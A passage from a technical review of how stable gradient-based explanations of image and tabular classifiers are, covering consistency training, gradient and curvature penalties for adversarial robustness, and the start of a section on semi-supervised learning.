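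Any of the measures above can also test equivariance, the requirement from the previous section that flipping a photograph should flip its heatmap. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) found only a weak correlation between equivariance and stability under small perturbations, and recommends measuring both.

Equivariance can also be a training goal. *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* (Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to keep their Grad-CAM heatmaps consistent across image transformations. Contrastive learning makes matching pairs more similar and other pairs less similar, so a network that gave every image the same heatmap would do badly. The resulting heatmaps agreed better with regions people marked, and classification accuracy was comparable.

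### The scale problem

Halving all of a network's logits halves the input gradients without changing any predicted label. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the confidence falls from 98% to 88%. The squared difference between the gradients before and after a fixed perturbation falls by a factor of four. For the gradients (4, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 1), it drops from 32 to 8, although the credit still moves from x₁ to x₂ as before. Their cosine similarity stays at 0.06.

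Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, prove that this loophole exists in every network whose last layer is an ordinary fully connected one, since multiplying that layer's parameters by α multiplies all the logits by α. They also show that, for a small step of length ε, the cosine distance between two gradients is at most about

ε‖H‖_F / ‖∇S‖,

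where H is the Hessian and ∇S is the gradient at the end of the step. Scaling down the logits shrinks the numerator and the denominator together, so the limit stays where it was. A penalty on the Hessian alone can therefore fall without making the explanation any more stable.

When a small network was trained on artificial data with an extra loss term that rewards uncertain predictions, the distance between two neighbouring gradients shrank, but the gradients still pointed in very different directions.

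### The stability score in explanation consistency training

The scale problem affects the main evidence that explanation consistency training makes explanations more stable. Han and colleagues measured stability by

C(x) = ‖I(A(x)) − I(x)‖² / ‖A(x) − x‖²,

which is the square of the Lipschitz ratio for one particular perturbation. They tested networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, with adversarial perturbations of several sizes. ECT-SM had a substantially lower C(x) than ordinary supervised training, and also than virtual adversarial training (VAT), an output consistency method. So did ECT-hybrid, which combines the explanation and output losses. The comparison used one randomly chosen network out of five for each method.

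C(x) divides by the size of the perturbation but does not correct for the size of the attribution. If the perturbation is fixed, halving the logits cuts C(x) to a quarter. If A is ECT-SM's own gradient step, halving the logits also halves the step, and the effect on C(x) depends on how fast the gradient changes along it. For the two-weight score in the previous section, the squared change in the gradient was 0.65 and the squared length of the step was 0.05, so C(x) is 13. Halving the score reduces these to 0.0406 and 0.0125, so C(x) is 3.25, again a quarter of its original value. But a longer step might not change the gradient any further, in which case halving the logits would cut the numerator and denominator equally and C(x) would stay the same.

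Han and colleagues found that C(x) fell as they increased the perturbation. It would have stayed constant for a score like the one in the two-weight example, so in their networks the change in the gradient must have grown more slowly than the step. Halving the logits would therefore probably reduce C(x) by less than a factor of four with their gradient step. But part of ECT's advantage may come from the smaller norms of its attributions, which Han and colleagues count as a benefit for stability, and we can't tell how much from C(x). Dividing C(x) by ‖I(x)‖² would remove this effect for a fixed perturbation. A few sample heatmaps offer some evidence that doesn't depend on scale. Those from ECT looked smoother than those from VAT, which were speckled with noise.

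### Aligning the gradients

Joo and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the angle between the gradients as well as the distance. At each training step they add random noise to the image, compute the gradient of the correct class's logit at both points, and minimise

classification loss + λ₁ · ½(1 − cosine similarity) + λ₂ · distance,

where the distance is the plain one, not its square. To save time, they treat the original image's gradient as a constant and train only through the gradient of the noisy copy. This made training about 25% faster with no significant loss of accuracy or stability.

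They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, after replacing its ReLU units with a smooth approximation. The table shows the average cosine similarity between an image's gradient and that of a randomly perturbed copy, at the strongest of three noise levels.

| Training | Similarity, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Similarity, ImageNet subset | Accuracy, ImageNet subset |
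|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.724 | 94.0% | 0.790 | 79.0% |
| Hessian penalty | 0.864 | 93.3% | 0.830 | 78.9% |
| Distance penalty | 0.908 | 93.3% | 0.913 | 78.0% |
| Distance and cosine penalty | 0.931 | 93.0% | 0.942 | 78.0% |

The combined penalty gave the best results, but the distance penalty alone produced 89% of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and 81% on the ImageNet subset. So these networks mostly aligned their gradients, although a network could also satisfy a distance penalty by shrinking them. This makes it more likely that part of the gain Han and colleagues reported is real, though their networks were smaller and used ReLU units.

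The comparison somewhat favours the combined method, because it trains on cosine similarity, the same measure the table reports. Joo and colleagues also chose each method's settings to maximise this score, as long as accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point. The combined method also did better than the distance penalty in a test that inserts an image's pixels in order of importance and tracks the network's confidence. On CIFAR-10, the combined method took 4.1 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 9.0 times for the Hessian penalty.

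Cosine similarity can also be high when the explanations are poor. When Joo and colleagues used a strong cosine penalty without the distance term, some networks produced heatmaps that highlighted the edges in every image, whatever it showed. These heatmaps scored very high on similarity but poorly on the insertion test. Mehrpanah and colleagues warn of a more extreme case, in which a network reaches its highest stability only after its accuracy has fallen to chance. Measuring similarity can't reveal this kind of failure, because the explanations really are similar.

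### Protecting the most important features

Cosine similarity treats a change of 1 in any score alike, so the two swaps of neighbouring features in the table above reduce it equally. But a user who sees only the top of the list may care much more about some changes than others. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, 2020) therefore weights the penalty by importance. Let a be a pixel's Integrated Gradients score and Δ the change in it when the image changes. If Δ has the opposite sign to a, it moves the score towards or past zero, and the penalty is |Δ|. If Δ has the same sign as a, it moves the score further from zero, and the penalty is |a · Δ|.

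A pixel that falls from 5 to 3 therefore adds 2 to the penalty. A pixel that rises from 0.1 to 5.1 adds only 0.5, even though it might displace one of the most important pixels. So the penalty discourages reducing the attribution of important pixels but does little to stop unimportant ones from gaining it. A second regulariser may help. It rewards attributions that concentrate on a few pixels for the correct class and spread evenly over the image for the runner-up class.

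Sarkar and colleagues trained on attacked images and compared their method with ordinary adversarial training and with RAR, an earlier method that penalises changes in Integrated Gradients under attack. They then attacked the explanations and measured the percentage of the top k pixels that stayed in the top k. The median on Fashion-MNIST was 39.0% for an ordinary network, 46.1% for adversarial training, 72.1% for RAR and 81.5% for the new method. On photographs of flowers, the figures were 8.1%, 55.9%, 66.3% and 69.5%. All three defences lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by about five percentage points. Using either of the new method's two regularisers alone gave about 79% on Fashion-MNIST, so their effects largely overlap.

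The choice of measure changes how good these results look. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 81.0% of the top pixels were still top pixels after the attack, but Kendall's rank correlation was only 0.35. Most of the important pixels stayed important while much of the ordering changed.

Sarkar and colleagues also used rank correlation to check whether training had distorted the explanations, by comparing each network's attributions with those of an ordinary network. On the flower photographs the correlation was 0.90 for their method and 0.72 for adversarial training, so their method changed the attributions less. Its attributions aren't necessarily more faithful, because the trained network may rely on different pixels from the ordinary one.

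### Explanation thickness

*Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents R2ET, which aims directly at keeping the same features in the top k. An example with six features of a person shows why this is needed. Savings, income and education have the highest scores, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and having a spouse scores 0.4. One altered attribution lowers income to 0.3 and raises spouse to 0.7, so spouse replaces income in the top three. Another lowers several scores but leaves the top three in place. The squared distance from the original is 0.34 for the first and 0.36 for the second, so by that measure the harmless change is slightly worse.

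Their alternative, explanation thickness, is based on the gap between two features' scores, Iᵢ(x) − Iⱼ(x), where feature i is in the top k and feature j is not. An attacker must push this gap below zero to swap the two features' ranks. Thickness is the average gap along the straight line from the input to a perturbed copy, averaged over many copies and all such pairs, so it is high if the gaps start large and stay large nearby. For example, if the scores at the original input are (5, 4, 1, 0) and k = 2, the gaps there are 4, 5, 3 and 4, which average 4.

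Computing thickness at every training step would take too many gradient calculations. Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound that depends only on the gap at the original input and on the Hessian, and they train with

classification loss − λ₁ · (sum of the gaps) + λ₂ · ‖H‖.

The method requires two extra backward passes per example. It takes the top k features from the network's own ranking at the previous training step, so it doesn't need to be given a correct ranking. The penalty therefore reinforces the network's existing ranking, even if that ranking is poor.

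A related result gives a guarantee. No perturbation shorter than

(Iᵢ − Iⱼ) / max‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖

can swap features i and j, where Hᵢ is the i-th row of the Hessian and the maximum is over the neighbourhood. If the gap is 3 and the denominator is 10, a swap requires a change of at least 0.3. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so it has no scale problem. The training loss uses a weighted difference instead, which does depend on scale, because Chen and colleagues found the ratio less stable to train with.

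Minimising the R2ET loss is provably equivalent to a form of adversarial training in which an attacker shrinks the gaps as far as possible and training then enlarges them. The proof assumes that attributions change linearly with the input, so it applies to small perturbations. It also lets the attacker use a different perturbation for each pair of features, within a shared budget, whereas a real attacker has to use the same perturbation for every pair. R2ET avoids searching for an attack at every training step, which earlier methods did with around 40 iterations per example.

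Chen and colleagues tested R2ET against two attacks, one that maximises the squared distance between attributions and one that targets their ranking. On ADHD, a set of brain networks with 6,555 features, an ordinary network kept 81.1% of its top 50 features under the squared-distance attack but only 45.5% under the ranking attack. Testing with only the squared-distance attack would have made the network look far more stable than it was. On CIFAR-10 the attacks had similar effects, with 68.3% of the top features kept under the squared-distance attack and 66.5% under the ranking attack.

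The next table shows the overlap under the ranking attack. Bank and COMPAS are datasets of personal data with 18 and 16 features, and their overlap is for the top 8 features.

| Training | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 84.2% | 59.0% | 66.5% | 45.5% |
| Hessian penalty only | 78.4% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 58.2% |
| Gap term only | 100.0% | 91.0% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 60.7% |
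| R2ET (both) | 80.4% | 92.0% | 85.7% | 75.0% | 71.6% |

R2ET combines a Hessian penalty with a gap term, and it clearly outperformed both only on ADHD. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it did about as well as the Hessian penalty alone. On Bank it did worse than ordinary training, while the gap term alone kept every top feature in place. The baseline for COMPAS is 50% overlap, because two random sets of 8 features out of 16 share half their features on average. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation, without any penalty, reached 99.5% on COMPAS, more than any version of R2ET.

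R2ET also beat an adversarial training baseline on most datasets, but this comparison does not test the proved equivalence. The baseline trained the network to classify the attacked inputs correctly, and its loss had no term for the explanation.

The best evidence for thickness as a measure is its correlation with the number of steps an attacker needs to swap the first pair of features. Across individual inputs from COMPAS, that correlation was 0.89, while the correlation between the number of steps and the size of the Hessian was 0.06. This fits the formula for the guarantee, in which low curvature offers little protection if the gap is tiny. But both figures come from one small dataset and a network already trained to increase thickness.

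### Shifts that do no harm

Top-k overlap can fall sharply when a heatmap's pixels only shift locally, as the noise tests by Ghorbani and colleagues suggested. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue that this exaggerates how fragile explanations are. They also show that random noise can look as damaging as a deliberate attack by the usual measures. Their alternative, LENS, counts an original top pixel as preserved if any new top pixel lies within w positions of it, so w = 1 gives a 3 by 3 window. Before computing rank correlation, they average each pixel's score with those of its neighbours.

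In one flower photograph, only 14% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 after the attack. Counting matches within one pixel (w = 1) raised this to 37%, and within two pixels (w = 2) to 62%. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, setting w = 1 raised the average from about 40% to over 90%, so by this measure the attack mostly moved importance by about a pixel.

Part of the increase is automatic, though. These tests used the top 100 pixels of 784-pixel images. If 100 pixels were scattered at random, they would cover 13% of the image, while their 3 by 3 windows would cover about 70%. Real heatmaps are more clustered, so their windows would cover less, but a score of 90% is still weaker evidence of similarity under LENS than under plain overlap. To interpret a score fairly, we need to know what two unrelated heatmaps would get.

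Whether a small shift in an explanation is harmless also depends on the use. It hardly matters when checking whether a network relied on the flower or the leaf, but it could matter for a tiny lesion on a scan. In a table of personal data, neighbouring columns have no special connection, so the idea of a small shift doesn't apply.

Kamath and colleagues also propose choosing top pixels from different parts of the image, because the highest scores often cluster in one small region even when several parts of the object matter. They report that adversarially trained networks have more stable attributions on small datasets but not on larger ones.

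### Unstable methods and unstable networks

An explanation can change because the attribution method is erratic or because the network itself responds differently to the two inputs. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual tests don't distinguish these causes. A small change to the pixels can greatly change the network's response, and an explanation that stayed the same would then be suspicious. In their experiment, adding uniform noise of up to 0.05 to an image made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%.

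One proposed score compares attributions only between inputs that the network treats as similar, meaning that the inputs are close and the predicted class's logit differs by at most a set amount. For each test image, a small generator network is trained to produce such near-copies, and the score is the average distance between the attributions. A test compared rankings of several attribution methods on well-trained networks and on networks whose training was stopped early, which had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10. An existing sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last on the better network and fourth on the worse one, while the new score gave the same ranking on both.

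A consistent ranking doesn't prove that the score measures only the attribution method. The score uses plain distance without rescaling the attributions, so a method that always produces small numbers will look stable on any network. A network can also give two inputs similar logits while treating them differently. For example, the logit max(4x₁, 4x₂) + x₃ is 4.5 at both (1.00, 0.99, 0.50) and (0.99, 1.00, 0.50), but the gradients are (4, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 1). Both gradients are correct, so the instability comes from the network, but the new score would count it against the attribution method.

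The objection matters most for studies that compare attribution methods. Consistency training keeps the method fixed and changes the network, so its tests should detect instability in the network. These tests still need to check that the prediction has stayed roughly the same, because a faithful explanation may have to change when the prediction does.

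## Whether consistent explanations imply consistent predictions

The consistency loss in ECT-SM penalises changes in the explanation but not changes in the output. Han and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to penalise output changes, because a network with consistent explanations must also have consistent outputs. This argument is wrong, and a straight line is a counterexample. If it were right, penalising changes in the explanation would necessarily stabilise predictions too.

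### The argument

It has three steps.

1. A score h is *locally difference-bounded* by its explanation I if, for every input x₀, there are a distance δ > 0 and a constant L such that |h(x) − h(x₀)| ≤ L‖I(x) − I(x₀)‖ for every x within δ of x₀. Where this holds, nearby inputs with the same explanation must have the same output.
2. Many explanation methods describe the output as a weighted sum of the inputs, h(x) = I(x)ᵀx + b. Han and colleagues state that any score of this form meets the condition in step 1. They add that saliency maps have this form, because a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score by its gradient times the input, plus a constant.
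3. Explanation consistency therefore generally implies output consistency, while output consistency does not imply explanation consistency.

Step 1 is a definition, and the conclusion drawn from it is sound. Han and colleagues adapted the definition from *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), which uses the inequality for a different purpose. The networks in that paper compute a weighted sum of concepts found in the input, and the weights are the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require the weights to change by at most L times the change in the concepts. This limits how much the explanation can change with the input, but not how much the output can. For example, in ordinary linear regression, which their model generalises, the output changes with the input even though the weights stay fixed.

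### A steep straight line

Step 2 fails for h(x) = 10x. This score has the required form, with I(x) = 10 and b = 0. Its gradient is 10 everywhere, so the explanation consistency loss is zero for every perturbation. Yet changing x by 0.1 changes the output by 1, so the condition in step 1 becomes 1 ≤ L × 0, which no L satisfies.

The predicted label can also change while the explanation stays the same. Let h be the first class's logit minus the second's. The classifier predicts the first class with 62% probability at x = 0.05 and the second class with 62% probability at x = −0.05, but the explanation is the same at both points. The linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s described earlier, whose error rate rose to 99% under a small attack, is a practical example. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), which proposes a set of reliability scores for explanations, uses a linear model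 as its example of perfect stability, and the model gets the top score whatever its weights are.

Writing out the change in the output shows what step 2 leaves out:

h(x) − h(x₀) = I(x)ᵀ(x − x₀) + (I(x) − I(x₀))ᵀx₀.

If the explanation is constant, the second term is zero, but the first term, the explanation multiplied by the change in the input, remains. For h(x) = 10x, the first term accounts for the whole change in h.

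The Taylor expansion around x₀ also has an intercept, b = h(x₀) − ∇h(x₀)ᵀx₀, which depends on x₀. Two inputs therefore generally have different intercepts, and this difference adds a third term to the change in prediction. In the earlier two-weight example, S(x) = ½(4x₁² + x₂²), moving from (0.5, 1) to (0.3, 0.9) lowers the score by 0.415. The first term contributes −0.33, the second −0.50, and the change of intercept +0.415. Some networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms, have a fixed intercept, but they still have the first term.

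Equal input gradients cancel in Han and colleagues' penalty, however large they are, so the penalty does not bound the gradient's size. Han and colleagues say that it does, and that this makes the network inherently robust to attack, but the earlier work they cite for this robustness penalises the size of the gradient itself.

The condition in step 1 can hold for a curved score, but it weakens as the curvature falls. Take h(x) = 10x + (c/2)x² near x = 0. A small step δ changes the output by about 10δ and the gradient by cδ, so L has to be about 10/c. That is 10 when c = 1 and 1,000 when c = 0.01, and no L is large enough when c = 0. The consistency loss pushes c towards zero, so the condition guarantees less as the training works better. The logits of a ReLU network have a constant gradient within each linear region, so they fail the condition at every input inside a region, except where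 the gradient is zero.

The attention version of the argument has the same gap. Han and colleagues say that consistent attention implies consistent output when the layer after the attention is linear. But the output depends on the word vectors as well as the attention weights, and replacing a word changes its vector. For example, a network might give all ten words of a text equal attention and average their scores. Replacing a word that scores +5 with one that scores −5 would then lower the output by 1 without changing the attention.

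### Steady outputs with unsteady gradients

Han and colleagues are right that output consistency does not imply explanation consistency. The score h(x) = 0.01 sin(1000x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, so changing the input can't change it by more than 0.02. Its gradient is 10 cos(1000x). Moving from x = 0 to x = π/1000, about 0.003, leaves the score at 0 but changes the gradient from 10 to −10, which gives a penalty of 400.

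The attacks on heatmaps described earlier exploit the same possibility in real networks. Han and colleagues also saw signs of it when they trained on Fashion-MNIST with VAT, the output consistency method. The explanation consistency loss went up and down instead of settling. They suggest that VAT kept the outputs consistent by making the network's decision patterns increasingly complicated.

### A bound with two terms

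A correct version of the implication needs to include the size of the gradient. Let κ be the most that the gradient of h can change per unit of distance near x. Then

|h(x + δ) − h(x)| ≤ ‖∇h(x)‖‖δ‖ + (κ/2)‖δ‖².

This follows from considering the straight line from x to x + δ. A fraction t of the way along, the gradient differs from ∇h(x) by at most κt‖δ‖, so its length is at most ‖∇h(x)‖ + κt‖δ‖. The output changes by at most ‖δ‖ times the average of this bound along the line. Since t averages ½, the change is at most ‖∇h(x)‖‖δ‖ + ½κ‖δ‖².

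For h(x) = 10x and a step of 0.1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. For h(x) = 100x² at x = 0, the gradient is zero but κ is 200, and the same step again changes the output by 1. A penalty on the size of the gradient at x = 0 would miss this change, just as the consistency loss misses the steep slope of 10x. To guarantee robustness through this bound, a network needs both small gradients and small curvature, but the consistency loss targets only the curvature.

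The upper bound can be very loose. For the sine wave above, κ is 10,000, so at x = 0 the bound allows a step of 0.1 to change the output by as much as 51, but no step from there can change it by more than 0.01. A network can therefore be robust without meeting the bound's conditions, although there is no obvious way to train a network to be robust like this.

Several papers use versions of this bound. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) replaces the curvature term with the largest error that a linear approximation of the loss makes within the attacker's range. This version needs no second derivatives, but the attacked loss still approaches the original loss only if both terms approach zero. *SOAR* (2020) derives a training penalty from a second-order expansion of the loss, so the penalty includes both the gradient and the Hessian.

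*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* applies the bound to changes in an image's background. It argues that penalising shifts in the explanation reduces both terms, because the network learns to rely less on the background. If the explanation is the gradient, the penalty does reduce the second term, but it need not reduce the first, because a linear classifier can rely heavily on the background and still have perfectly stable gradients. Any reduction in the first term would have to come from elsewhere in the method, which also trains the network to keep its predictions steady under attack.

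Low curvature does force the gradient to be small if h is a probability and its curvature is at most κ everywhere. If the slope at x is g, then h rises by at least 2gt − κt² from a distance t behind x to a distance t ahead of it. At t = g/κ this equals g²/κ. A probability cannot rise by more than 1, so g can be at most √κ. A slope of 10 therefore requires a curvature of at least 100 somewhere. Logits are unbounded, so the steep line remains a counterexample for them. Even for probabilities, training penalises curvature only near the training inputs, and the argument may need low curvature further away.

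Low curvature has a different benefit, which Han and colleagues could have claimed without any extra condition. By the same reasoning as before,

|h(x + δ) − h(x) − ∇h(x)ᵀδ| ≤ (κ/2)‖δ‖².

The explanation at x then predicts how the output will change nearby, whether the change is small or large. For h(x) = 10x, it correctly predicts that a step of 0.1 will change the output by 1. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study a related question for tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it helps a user who already knows the model's prediction at a point narrow down what the model might predict elsewhere. They prove that gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general, but are informative about functions with low gradients and low curvature.

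### Whether training shrinks the gradients anyway

Defenders of explanation consistency training can reply that networks in practice don't learn steep linear functions. Shrinking the gradients is one way to lower the penalty, and the saliency maps of the ECT networks did have much smaller norms. Han and colleagues also tracked both losses during training on Fashion-MNIST. Both kept rising with labelled data alone but settled with ECT-SM, although ECT-SM penalises only the explanation. Han and colleagues present this as support for their theoretical result, but the evidence comes from one small network trained on five random splits of one dataset, and a steep linear score would still be a counterexample to the theory.

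Smaller gradients also don't protect a label by themselves. In the classifier with h(x) = 10x, an input at 0.05 has a logit difference of 0.5 and a slope of 10, so the decision boundary is 0.5/10 = 0.05 away. Halving the logits gives 0.25/5, which is the same distance. The output consistency loss falls to a quarter, but an attacker needs exactly the same change as before. This is the scale problem from the previous section, and it affects the training curves too, since both losses depend on scale. Robust labels require a gradient that is small relative to the gap between the logits. (A penalty on Integrated Gradients computed for the loss is a different matter, because those attributions sum to the change in the loss and so can bound it.)

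### Penalties on the size of the gradient

Researchers had tried penalising each term of the bound before explanation consistency training existed. The gradient came first. In 1992 Drucker and Le Cun proposed adding the squared input gradient of the loss to the training objective, a method they called double backpropagation, to help networks generalise. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence. They minimised

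ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖²

on three sets of small images of digits and letters. The resulting networks held up well against adversarial images made to fool other networks. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better against perturbations no larger than those used in its training, but the gradient penalty generally did better against larger ones. When the attacker used the defended network's own gradients, however, the network seemed vulnerable. This would make sense if its gradients were small at the original images but grew quickly nearby, as with 100x², though Ross and Doshi-Velez did not measure curvature.

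The researchers also hoped for better explanations, and they judged by eye that the input gradients were smoother and easier to interpret. In a pilot study, 11 people looked at adversarial images and chose the labels they found most plausible. For handwritten digits, their first choice was the label the attacker wanted for 16.4% of images made against gradient-penalised networks, and for 2.0% of those made against ordinary ones. With so few participants, this only suggests that attacks more often had to make a digit look like another digit to fool the penalised networks.

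Later researchers mostly found gradient penalties much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) attribute this to the ReLU activation function. They penalised the loss gradient of a transformer with smooth activation functions, training it only on clean ImageNet photographs. Under a strong standard attack that changed each pixel by up to 4/255, the network classified 51.6% of images correctly, compared with 56.1% after adversarial training, and training took about 60% as much computation. The penalty also worked on a ResNet-50, an older type of network, after they replaced its ReLU units with smooth ones. With ReLU, accuracy on clean images fell sharply and robustness barely improved.

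The bound suggests that this is because the gradient of a ReLU network can change abruptly where a unit switches on or off. The gradient at one image does not limit the gradient just across the nearest such boundary, so reducing the gradient at that image may achieve little. A smooth activation makes the gradient change gradually. The comparison is consistent with the idea that a gradient penalty works only when something else keeps the curvature low, but it did not measure the networks' input curvature.

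### Penalties on curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. They noticed that adversarial training greatly reduced the curvature of the loss, and wanted to know whether this was the cause of the robustness or a side effect. Treating the loss as quadratic near an image, they proved that the shortest perturbation that changes the label has a length of at least

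(‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1),

where g is the gradient of the loss, ν is its greatest curvature, and c is how much the loss can rise before the label changes. Suppose c is 1. With a gradient of length 1, reducing the curvature from 4 to almost 0 doubles this minimum distance, from 0.5 to 1. With a gradient of length 10, the same reduction raises it only from 0.098 to 0.100. Flattening a steep loss does very little for its robustness.

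They then trained networks with the curvature penalty described earlier, which they call CURE, choosing each step from the signs of the loss gradient. Twenty epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 gave these accuracies, with an attack that changes each pixel by up to 8 out of 255:

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
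| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

A defence can appear to work only because the attacker can't use its gradients, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried stronger attacks on the WideResNet. Extending the attack from 20 steps to 100 lowered the network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients left it at 44.5%. The robustness therefore seems genuine, and they conclude that low curvature is a main reason adversarial training works.

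But CURE penalises more than the curvature of the logits, because it uses the gradient of the loss. For the steep line h(x) = 10x, with the first class correct, the loss is log(1 + e^(−10x)). Its gradient is −3.8 at x = 0.05 and −6.2 at x = −0.05, so a step between them gives a penalty of about 6. The ECT-SM penalty on the logit is zero for the same step. The loss curves near the decision boundary even when the logits are linear, and it curves more when they are steep. CURE can therefore reduce steepness near the boundary, where it matters most, so its success is only indirect evidence that a consistency loss on logits would work.

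### Testing the two penalties separately

*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct test of the two terms. Its method reduces curvature relative to the size of the gradient, so scaling everything down isn't enough. It uses smooth activation functions that can become nearly linear, and it limits how much each layer can stretch its input. The paper compares several kinds of training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table gives the average sizes of the loss's gradient and Hessian on test images, and the accuracy under attacks of total length 0.1 and 0.2. All the networks had clean accuracy between 76% and 78%.

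| Training | Gradient | Hessian | Accuracy, attack of 0.1 | Accuracy, attack of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature design | 22.0 | 1,144 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Smooth activation and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Low-curvature design and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
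| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Two methods cut the Hessian by more than 80% but left the gradient large, and they gained about two percentage points at most. Every method that roughly halved the gradient gained more than 23 points against the smaller attack. This is strong evidence against relying on low curvature alone, but it does not show that small gradients are enough, because the gradient penalty also cut the Hessian almost eightfold. Srinivas and colleagues think this happens partly because the curvature of the loss depends on the gradients of the logits.

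Curvature matters more as the attack gets larger. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty gained 0.8 points against an attack of 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.2, even though the combined network had slightly larger gradients. The bound predicts this pattern because its curvature term grows with the square of the step, but it is much less reliable for predicting the size of the effect. With the table's averages and a step of 0.1, it gives a limit of 32 for the ordinary network and 7.9 for the low-curvature one, but this fourfold improvement hardly shows in the accuracies.

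CURE's results support the reply that consistency penalties also shrink gradients. CURE reduced the gradient as much as the explicit gradient penalty did. It also made the labels harder to change, which rescaling the logits would not have done, so the reduction can't have been only a change of scale. ECT-SM is less certain to do the same, because it uses the gradient of a class score.

Reducing curvature too much can also lower robustness. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the curvature of the activation functions in adversarially trained networks. Robustness was highest at intermediate values, and they suggest that flatter activations make the network too inflexible. They ran each setting once, and the curvature of the activation functions is only indirectly related to how the loss curves as the input changes.

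ECT-hybrid, which adds an output consistency loss to ECT-SM, comes closer to covering both terms. Under small random noise with variance σ², the average squared change in a score is about σ²‖∇h‖², so an output consistency loss penalizes the size of the gradient. This loss is not redundant, because consistent explanations don't guarantee consistent outputs. For h(x) = 10x and a step of 0.1, the explanation loss is 0 and the output loss is 1.

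## Semi-supervised learning with consistent explanations

Han and colleagues designed explanation consistency training to help networks learn from unlabelled data, so the first test is whether it makes a classifier more accurate when few examples have labels, and whether it improves accuracy more than earlier output consistency methods.

### How unlabelled examples help

In semi-supervised learning, a network trains on a small set of labelled examples and a much larger set of unlabelled ones. A hospital might have thousands of scans but only enough specialist time to label a few hundred. Researchers usually simulate this setting by discarding most of the labels from a fully labelled dataset.

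Unlabelled examples show where the data lie, even though they can't show that a prediction is wrong. Suppose examples of class A are spread evenly between 0 and 2 on some measurement, and examples of class B between 3 and 5. Only two examples have labels, an A at 0 and a B at 3. Given only those two, the natural decision boundary is halfway between them, at 1.5, which misclassifies a quarter of class A. The unlabelled examples show an empty gap between 2 and 3, and a boundary there classifies everything correctly.

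An output consistency loss can find that gap without labels, because it only assumes that a slight alteration leaves an example's true class unchanged. If the boundary is at 1.5, small changes to nearby examples change the predicted probabilities a lot, so the loss is high. If the boundary is in the gap, few examples are near it and the loss is low. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues demonstrated this in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in two dimensions. Early in training, the network gave different labels to points in the same cluster, and the loss was highest along the boundary that split them. Training then pushed the boundary out of the clusters, which in effect spread each label to the unlabelled points around it.

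However, the network generates its own targets, which may be wrong. If the consistency loss has too much weight, the network keeps its early mistakes instead of learning from the labels, a problem that Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) call confirmation bias in *Mean teachers are better role models*. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, found that unlabelled data can also drastically reduce accuracy if they come from different classes than the labelled data. They give the example of training a network to recognise ten people using unlabelled photographs of strangers.

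### The Π-model and Mean Teacher

The simplest output consistency method is the Π-model, which Laine and Aila (2016) describe in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*. Each image goes through the network twice, with different random shifts and noise, and with different units switched off at random. The loss is the squared difference between the two sets of class probabilities. Its weight starts at zero and rises over the first 80 passes through the data. When Laine and Aila raised it too quickly, the network tended to get stuck in a solution that did not classify the images in any meaningful way. (A network that gives every image the same output has a consistency loss of zero.)

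Mean Teacher makes the targets more reliable by keeping a second copy of the network, the teacher. The teacher's weights θ′ are a running average of the weights θ of the network in training, the student:

θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ.

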